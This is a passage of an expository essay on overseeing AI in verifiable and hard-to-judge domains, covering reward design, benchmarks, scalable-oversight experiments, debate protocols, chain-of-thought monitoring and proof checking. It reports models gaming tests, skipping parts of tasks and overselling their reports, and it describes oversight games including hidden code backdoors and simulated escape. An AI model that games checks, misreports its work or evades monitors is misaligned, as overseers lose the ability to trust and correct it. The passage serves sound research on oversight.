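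Programs also grade answers much faster than people do. According to the explainer *Why AI runs away in verifiable domains*, a mathematics grader runs in milliseconds, while a person comparing two answers takes seconds to minutes. Sixteen attempts at each of 100,000 problems make 1.6 million answers. One person would need about 13 working years to rate them at a minute each, while a program that takes ten milliseconds per answer would finish in under five hours.

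More importantly for oversight, the grader's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. A contractor may accept a long derivation because it looks right, but comparing a final answer with the key is as easy for an olympiad problem as for a sum. Sometimes nobody has to know the answer in advance, since a program can confirm the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them. So for questions like these, the training signal stays reliable even when no rater could judge the attempt. The grader checks only the answer, though, so an attempt that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets the full reward.

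### Wei's argument

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general prediction in 2025. "The ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable" it is, and AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
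- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
- Developers can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

The last condition is the easiest to get around, because a developer can average many pass-or-fail results. According to Wei, the conditions matter because a network learns most when it can make many adjustments and each one carries a lot of information. Human ratings meet nearly all of the conditions poorly, since raters often disagree and each judgement takes a person's time.

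Some tasks are unsuited to this kind of training because checking an answer takes longer than producing one. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can also take longer than writing the essay. These cases are exceptions to Leike's principle that evaluating is easier than producing, and they have little to do with deception or how hard the task is.

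Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but once somebody has written good tests, a program can check any number of solutions. With an answer key, a program can do the same for a competition problem. People now have most of their influence over training in these subjects when they write the tests and answer keys.

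Wei's clearest case is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length one, meets all five conditions. A model trained in the usual way has to do well on problems it hasn't seen, but here people wanted the answer to a single open problem, so it didn't matter whether the system learned anything else from the search.

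Wei's essay is too optimistic in saying that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can check what a visitor sees, but would not discover by clicking through the online shop from the earlier sections that two customers can pay for the last item. Wei also argues from past benchmarks. Most have been easy to verify, and AI has solved them. But a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, as Wei half acknowledges, so the record is much clearer evidence of fast progress on gradable tasks than of slow progress on the rest.

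### Longer tasks, mostly of one kind

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, to show how long each one takes a person. A model then makes six attempts at each, and METR fits a curve of the form

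$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. It is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours, and usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

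From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast based on that trend, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. When the forecast was made, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. The recent doubling time is about three to four months. METR (2026) put it at 89 days for models since 2024, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for a trend that starts a year earlier.

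The speed of the trend is better established than the length of the time horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would more than double or halve a model's horizon. METR's tests had also become too easy. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

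These tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times had no background on the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. The second finding matters most here because an automatic score may leave out what a colleague would check before accepting the work.

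Models have improved fastest at mathematics problems with an answer key. FrontierMath is a set of problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest problems are in Tier 4, and the best model solved about 5% of them when the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

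AI agents have also improved quickly, from a low start, at work that people have to judge. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures the share of results that people judge at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. More than half of the best agent's projects still fell short of a professional's, but the sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that progress doesn't stop at tasks a program can grade.

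Models do worse on tests of ordinary office work and research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six models handled tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them led its overall index of capabilities. The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks, including the design of new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

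Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had asked agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and object mainly to forecasts that use results on automatically scored tasks to predict that research will be automated. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but it is harder to tell whether it is growing, because no common scale measures performance on both problems with an answer key and research papers. Comparing percentages wouldn't settle this, because a score near 100% can't rise much further. The gap in percentages would eventually shrink, even though the gap in underlying skill could still be widening.

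Companies' internal data support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR hadn't measured horizons that long and had warned against reading its chart that far up, so the comparison is evidence against the extrapolation rather than against METR's data. It still suggests that people deciding how much work to give a model should discount benchmark figures heavily.

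### Writing the test instead of rating the answer

When a program grades a model's work, people influence the model mainly by deciding what the program checks. Suppose a developer trains a model to write code for online shops, and the tests place one order at a time. Code that lets two customers pay for the last item passes every test, so training reinforces whatever habits produced it. If somebody adds a test that places two orders at the same instant, every attempt with this bug fails. The person who adds that test influences the model more than a rater who spots the bug in a single answer.

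A test writer's mistakes also have more influence than a rater's. In RLHF, other raters may outvote a careless one, but a faulty test gives the same wrong reward to every attempt it grades. Whoever writes the test therefore has meaningful influence only if someone also looks at samples of what passes. This check is most needed when models suddenly start passing a test every time.

Developers have extended this kind of training to open-ended work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single task. Suppose the shop's owner wants a memo on whether to change payment provider. An expert might write a rubric that gives three points for comparing fees at the shop's actual sales, two for explaining what happens to refunds and one for a clear recommendation, and subtracts four for any invented figure. A second model, the AI judge, marks which criteria apply to the memo. A memo that compares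 the fees and makes a clear recommendation but leaves out refunds gets four points out of six, and the training algorithm can use that score like any other reward.

Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of answers about health, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a model applied them. The doctors decided what a good answer should contain without reading every answer. Like the task splitting of 2018, a rubric replaces one fuzzy judgement with several simpler ones, and it has the same weakness. If the expert didn't think to include the provider's finances in the rubric, the memo could score six out of six while recommending a provider that is about to go bankrupt.

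An AI judge can also be wrong about the criteria on the list. *Why AI runs away in verifiable domains* argues that the judge then limits how good the model can get, because a model trained on its verdicts eventually gets better at getting high scores from the judge than at writing. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so on at least one very fuzzy task that limit is below human level.

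Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had similar trouble with AI reviewers in practice. The reviewers judged simple work reasonably well but often missed cheating unless their instructions described what to look for, and even then some accepted a misleading write-up. Their ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated got less done but looked better. Training on such ratings would make the problem worse. However, Greenblatt was using the reviewers to check finished work, and a judge with a detailed rubric for a known task has an easier job.

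### What models do when honest work doesn't pay

Reward hacking follows from the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose honest attempts at a hard programming task pass the tests 5% of the time, and a trick that fools the tests works 90% of the time. If the developers catch a share $c$ of the tricks and give them no reward, honest work pays better only when

$$0.9\,(1 - c) < 0.05$$

On the harder task, developers would have to catch more than 94% of the tricks. On an easier task, which honest attempts pass 80% of the time, catching 12% is enough. Extra penalties for cheating would lower both figures, but developers would still need to catch far more cheating on hard tasks, where it is also hardest to recognise.

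Claude Opus 4.7's 45% cheating rate and GPT-5.5's 29% rate of false reports come from impossible tasks, where a model has no honest way to pass. Rates on everyday, solvable work are probably much lower.

The same behaviour makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model in METR's standard set-up. Its time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated those runs that the number meant little by itself. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. At METR, several people check the runs that software or a colleague has flagged, so people still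 decide how to interpret some of the automatic scores.

Rates differ enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan published these in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, based on 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
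| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

All five models were developed when training on gradable tasks was routine, so such training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The rates for two Google models differ by more than 50 points. OpenAI's models had METR's highest rate in June and Gray Swan's lowest in December, although the two organisations ran different tests. Any such rate counts only detected cheating, so training against the detector will lower it whether the model stops cheating or learns to cheat less visibly.

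Greenblatt's account from April 2026 covers work where detection is difficult. It draws mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Greenblatt often ran unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks. When Opus 4.5 was given a small research project that began with reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't say so in its report. It tended to skip parts that were tricky and whose omission wouldn't be obvious. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. At least with that model, a supervisor could therefore catch many of these omissions with one question, but had to know there was a reason to ask.

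Greenblatt suspects that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader penalises visible failures but overlooks missing parts, a model can score well by leaving out the difficult part. Greenblatt thinks the behaviour came from a collection of habits that had earned rewards, rather than from a hidden plan. Models also seemed to be improving faster at making work look good than at making it good. Greenblatt concedes that this unusual way of using the models made the problems more visible, and that some people found OpenAI's coding agent less prone to overselling its work.

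Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would greatly diminish within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help with the grading, and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. Low cheating rates on a fixed set of scenarios are consistent with the predicted decline, but they provide almost no information about whether the behaviour will persist on these harder-to-check tasks.

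### Does the skill carry over?

If models that learn on gradable tasks also get better at everything else, developers won't need a reliable reward for every kind of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said models already generalise substantially from tasks with a check to tasks without one. He compared this to early language models, which generalised poorly when trained on a narrow set of texts and much better when trained on a large part of the internet. He said training on rewards had likewise begun with competition mathematics and was spreading to many other tasks. He had slight doubts only about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR or writing a novel.

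The Remote Labor Index fits this view. METR's follow-up work also found exponential trends in other subjects, though the time horizons differed greatly. Neither result distinguishes carry-over from direct training, because developers were also extending their training to more kinds of work. A model that does better on freelance projects may have learned from code, or from thousands of rubrics for similar projects. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train a model only on tasks that a program can grade, then have people compare its other work with that of the same model without that training.

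Bowkis and colleagues' point about ordinary writing, which is fuzzy but easy to judge, weakens part of the optimistic case. Developers could train models directly to write good prose, so good prose isn't evidence that skill spreads to tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The same applies to most freelance projects, since a client can usually tell whether a logo or a video is good enough.

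Bowkis and colleagues consider generalisation and scalable oversight the two main candidates for such tasks. With generalisation, developers would train a model on easier work and rely on the skill to transfer. They would have to predict whether it had, because nobody could grade the result reliably. The earlier experiments in which easy examples taught models to answer hard questions don't remove this problem. The hard questions still had answer keys, so the experiments tested a change in difficulty and not a change from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones.

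METR's evaluations suggest that technical skill and research judgement can develop at different speeds in the same model. In June, Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no earlier public model had managed, but on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It seems very likely that some technical skill carries over to research judgement, and these observations don't show that this has stopped. But a person supervising such a model can't infer from its skill at programming that it has chosen the right thing to measure.

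## 2025 and 2026: measuring how far assisted judging reaches

Where no program can grade the work, a person or a weaker model still has to judge it. Experiments up to 2024 hadn't shown how much stronger than its overseer a model can become before help from AI stops working. Researchers began to measure this in 2025, and their cleanest measurements came from experiments without human participants.

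### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between language models. One side, the Houdini, tries to get something past its overseer. The other side, the Guard, is usually weaker and tries to prevent it. The researchers had many models play both roles and gave each model two ratings per game, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

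$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected that models below some level of general ability would be unable to play a game at all, that skill would rise in a straight line above that level, and that it would level off once play was perfect. Results from a counting game roughly fit this pattern. In this game, two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, and ratings stopped rising once models had discovered this strategy.

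Four other games were closer to real oversight:

| Game | The Guard's job | As models got stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among them | Both sides improved, Guards faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a short program | Houdinis improved a lot, Guards barely |
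| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improved, Houdinis didn't |

In Backdoor Code, the game whose results look most worrying, stronger Houdinis more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their backdoors weren't harder to spot, and many were obvious to people. Real sabotage could be spread across several files, which this game didn't allow.

The debate result looks the most hopeful, because if stronger debaters are no better at fooling a judge, a person whose ability stays the same could go on judging them. However, the questions stayed equally hard throughout. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that a stronger judge may have known more of the answers without being any better at assessing the arguments. The result also provides little evidence about what happens when stronger debaters argue about harder questions, the case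 that matters for oversight.

### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to calculate whether a chain of overseers would work better than a single one. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Leike's levels and recursive reward modelling both depend on a similar chain. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

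Suppose a Guard would be 600 points ahead of a Houdini of the same general ability, and that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. If the Houdini is 800 points stronger than the Guard in general ability, a Guard overseeing it in a single step is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead of its opponent and wins 91% of the time, so all four win 68% of the time. Six steps would lower this slightly, to 67%, because the added steps create more risk than the smaller gaps remove.

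The chain helps here only because the Guard has a large advantage when both sides are equally able. Without that advantage, the Guard would have less than a 50% chance of winning at each link, and a single link would work better than a longer chain.

For a Houdini 400 points stronger than the first Guard, the best chains succeeded an estimated 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 13.5% in Mafia. On Chatbot Arena, a gap that size means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The estimate for Debate was 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Estimated success rates were lower for larger gaps.

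These percentages don't forecast how real systems would perform, because the researchers measured only single games and multiplied the results, and their Houdinis were ordinary models told to misbehave. In a real chain, an early failure could also corrupt the later links, as in recursive reward modelling. Still, the calculation implies that in any chain the task itself must give the overseer an advantage, because adding more overseers doesn't create one. A person could only be the first link, because human ability doesn't rise with each new model.

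### Making the liar point to the mistake

Debate is supposed to give the honest side that kind of advantage, but the obfuscated arguments Barnes and Christiano described take it away, because the honest side can't find the wrong step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find that step.

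1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and how likely the various combinations are.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim in the same way.
4. After several rounds, the subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

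If Alice says that a probability is too low, her score is the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) minus that probability. Suppose she has split a false claim into ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true and adds that they can't all be true. Alice picks a step and says 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the step is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the mistake.

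Like Bob, a code reviewer often suspects part of a program without being able to name a bug. In the paper's software example, Alice has to answer such doubts with enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test proves it. If her code fails in a way neither of them can identify, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

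The price is that Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting many steps a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being judged wrongly, the conclusion may change with a chance of at most

$$\rho \cdot \epsilon$$

where a small $\rho$ means a robust argument. Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, which gives $\rho = 4$. For the claim about 99 papers that Li and colleagues used, where exactly 50 are in favour, one bad paper is enough and $\rho$ is 50. The claim that ten parts of a program all work has a $\rho$ of 10.

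Fragile arguments quickly become impractical. With $d$ levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 when $\rho$ is 10. Bob's estimates must be precise enough to show a difference this small, and his work grows with the square of the precision. The bound on his work also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

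If Alice can't find a stable way to argue for a true claim, she loses. The researchers chose to err toward rejecting true claims, so instability makes the method less useful but doesn't help a liar. A claim like "This codebase has no serious bug" may fail unless Alice can support each part with overlapping evidence.

Alice also has to know the answer to every subclaim in her argument, which excludes a physicist who is rightly confident from experience but can't explain why step by step. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version has six authors, three of whom found and fixed the error.

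*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that debaters can follow the rules and argue honestly while pursuing a hidden aim, such as leaking information through the transcript. The theorem covers only whether the verdict is correct, and it assumes that the person who settles the last subclaim judges it correctly.

### Judges who have seen the model's answer

Real judges will usually know the model's answer, or be able to guess it. This exposes them to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when evidence in front of them contradicts it, and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports what they already believe. Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge a model that they know to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

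In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to a language model, and answered again. The model answered three of the four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model.

Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This made no clear difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong, which is when oversight is needed.

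The second experiment gave people much better conditions. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. One group also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a layperson in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped more.

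Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who got a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A long answer contains many claims, and most of them may be true even if the conclusion is false. Someone who confirms three of them online may well take that as support for the conclusion.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back, but the comparison gives no sign that seeing the answers improved anyone's judgement.

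These results also suggest a different explanation for some of the success of the 2022 sandwiching experiment. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant about an exam question were less likely to get it right. People may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the assistant. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it involves little checking and will stop helping as models learn more. It doesn't explain the success on long stories, where people could look up quotations.

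### Sending people the cases they judge better

Even if people add nothing on average, they may still help on particular cases. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes combining ratings by people and AI, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, tested both the proposal and the warning.

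The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

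The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, even though the people were clearly less accurate than the AI on the full set. Using the people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly than by the AI alone.

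The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Showing a pair of opposing arguments neither misled nor helped people, perhaps because people ignored the long text. Accuracy clearly improved only when people saw search results with selected quotations and no conclusion. This help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and they did no worse than without help on sentences it had judged incorrectly.

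With this help and a majority vote, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may account for some of that, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered it. A company that designs help for beginners would therefore have to keep testing it as the beginners learn.

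The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Based on the published figures, it misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them. Nobody checked those, so people had no meaningful influence over more than half of its errors. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off on the same data they used to report the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other data.

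### Doctors and a failing classifier

Even an AI system with a good record can break, and hospitals often count on doctors to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether they do in a randomised trial. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI classifier. They told participants that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

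The physicians using the classifier were 81% accurate in the first block, below the classifier's own 90%, and 58% accurate in the last. The classifier was always wrong by then, so they must have overruled it often. But after the first block, they were less accurate than physicians working without it.

Half of the physicians had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and had hoped it would make people less likely to defer, but it didn't. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the classifier's diagnosis first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that deciding first lowers accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that deciding first helps.

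The group that decided first also recorded diagnoses made without the classifier, and the accuracy of those diagnoses didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. These physicians had the skill to do better, but didn't use it after seeing the classifier's verdict. Their confidence in their own first diagnosis also dropped, and did so sooner than their trust in the classifier. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the classifier. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) similarly reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

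After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so. In the last block, the sound and picture of the heartbeat came from different recordings. This mismatch was an extra clue, but it may also have confused people, so that block's figures don't measure the effect of bad advice alone. The participants also had no patient to examine and never learned whether a diagnosis was right.

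Real failures may be slower and subtler than this one, and tired doctors who have lost practice may notice less. A hospital or manufacturer that follows thousands of cases could see a sudden change in the share of abnormal results, which a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend sharing responsibility with hospitals and manufacturers. The DeepMind experiment suggests another option, showing people the evidence without the verdict. Cognitive forcing, which only delays the verdict, wasn't enough in this trial.

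### People as the authority on their own values

The tasks in all of these experiments had right answers, and in each of them a better AI could in principle replace the people. Jain and colleagues argue that AI can't replace people on questions of human values, because what people want keeps changing and a model can't work out what they would want in a completely new situation without asking them. They write that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about their own preferences.

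That wording goes too far if it means people always describe their values correctly, because they can be rushed, misinformed or inconsistent. In a later exchange about the paper, the researchers explained that they meant people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to get. An action isn't in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for thinking about it.

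Their example was a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI system to follow. People discuss questions, and the AI turns their answers into a draft and describes what it would mean in particular situations. People's objections to these results may reveal values they forgot to mention, and the AI can point out where the objections contradict each other.

A critic accepted that people are the source of the values AI should learn, but not that they have to stay involved. The critic argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict what it would say. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. The critic also argued that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one. The critic thought trying to make people more consistent was a poor plan, and that AI systems should instead learn an account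 of human values that holds up even when people disagree and change their answers.

The objection is strong against the claim that people must approve every decision, since someone who knows a friend's taste well can order for them in a restaurant. But an accurate prediction of the committee's decisions includes its mistakes. If a persuasive proposal would fool the real members, the prediction will be that they approve it. Somebody also has to convene the committee now and then to check that the predictions are still accurate, especially for the new situations that Jain and colleagues have in mind.

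People can keep the final say on what AI should aim for and still lose the ability to check whether its work achieves that. In Wentworth's example, the people who approve the fusion generator are the authority on whether they want something that could become a bomb, but they don't know that the generator could become one.

### Reading the reasoning when the result is too hard to judge

A person who can't judge a model's work may still be able to read how the model arrived at it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer who might never find a bug in a payment system would still understand a note in which the model decides to skip the test for simultaneous orders because nobody will check. *Loss of oversight*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this text the most informative signal for monitoring models at present.

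The institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities for the report, and reviewed the literature. It summarised the findings in May 2026 in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The report found that current oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. They work because models reason in text and have a limited ability to game tests, and because researchers can interpret some of what happens inside them. Developers could change these features, or they could disappear as models improve. The report lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and concludes that newer methods aren't ready to make up for the loss.

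Latent reasoning is the most serious threat to people's ability to read a model's reasoning. A model that uses it works through a problem in its internal state, as long lists of numbers rather than words, and may write down only the answer. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason this way will replace today's. If they do, even skilled readers will lose one of their strongest means of oversight.

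AISI notes that written reasoning is usually, but not always, readable in today's models. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which lets a reader detect the behaviour they are looking for. Stuhlmüller's 2022 condition for visible reasoning was about faithfulness, but even a faithful record can be too long or too technical for a reader to spot the step that matters.

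Developers could train models to be honest or to make their reasoning clearer, but the experts disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use. Tests may not settle this, because models are getting better at recognising them and can change their behaviour in response. AISI recommends that developers protect existing means of oversight and measure how much each is deteriorating. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so people could lose some of their ability to oversee models without noticing.

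## 2026: computer-checked proofs and what is left for people to judge

Mathematics is the clearest case of people keeping influence over work they could not have produced. In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote about 13 million lines of formal proof in 11 days. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need more than 20 working years to get through them. Nobody had to, because a program checked every step. People only had to judge whether the agents had proved the intended statements, which takes a minute for some theorems but took five specialists weeks for another of the year's results.

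### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a formally written proof. The main one in 2026 was Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write three things in Lean, which in ordinary language come to this:

1. The definition: a number $n$ is even if there is a whole number $k$ with $n = k + k$.
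2. The statement: if $a$ and $b$ are even, then $a + b$ is even.
3. The proof: since $a$ is even, it equals $j + j$ for some $j$, and since $b$ is even, it equals $k + k$ for some $k$. Adding $j + k$ to itself gives $a + b$, so $a + b$ is even.

Lean then has to confirm that

$$(j + j) + (k + k) = (j + k) + (j + k)$$

which it does from the basic rules of addition, one rewriting at a time. If the proof had used $j + 2k$ instead, the two sides wouldn't match and Lean would reject it.

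A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does this final check. It rejects any bad step, whether the proof came from a professor or from a model that guesses, so nobody has to read the proof. People do have to trust the kernel, a few axioms (basic assumptions, of which Lean normally uses three), the definitions and the statement. If someone had mistakenly defined an even number as $k + k + k$, nearly the same proof would have worked, and Lean would have certified a fact about multiples of three.

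### Bugs in the kernel

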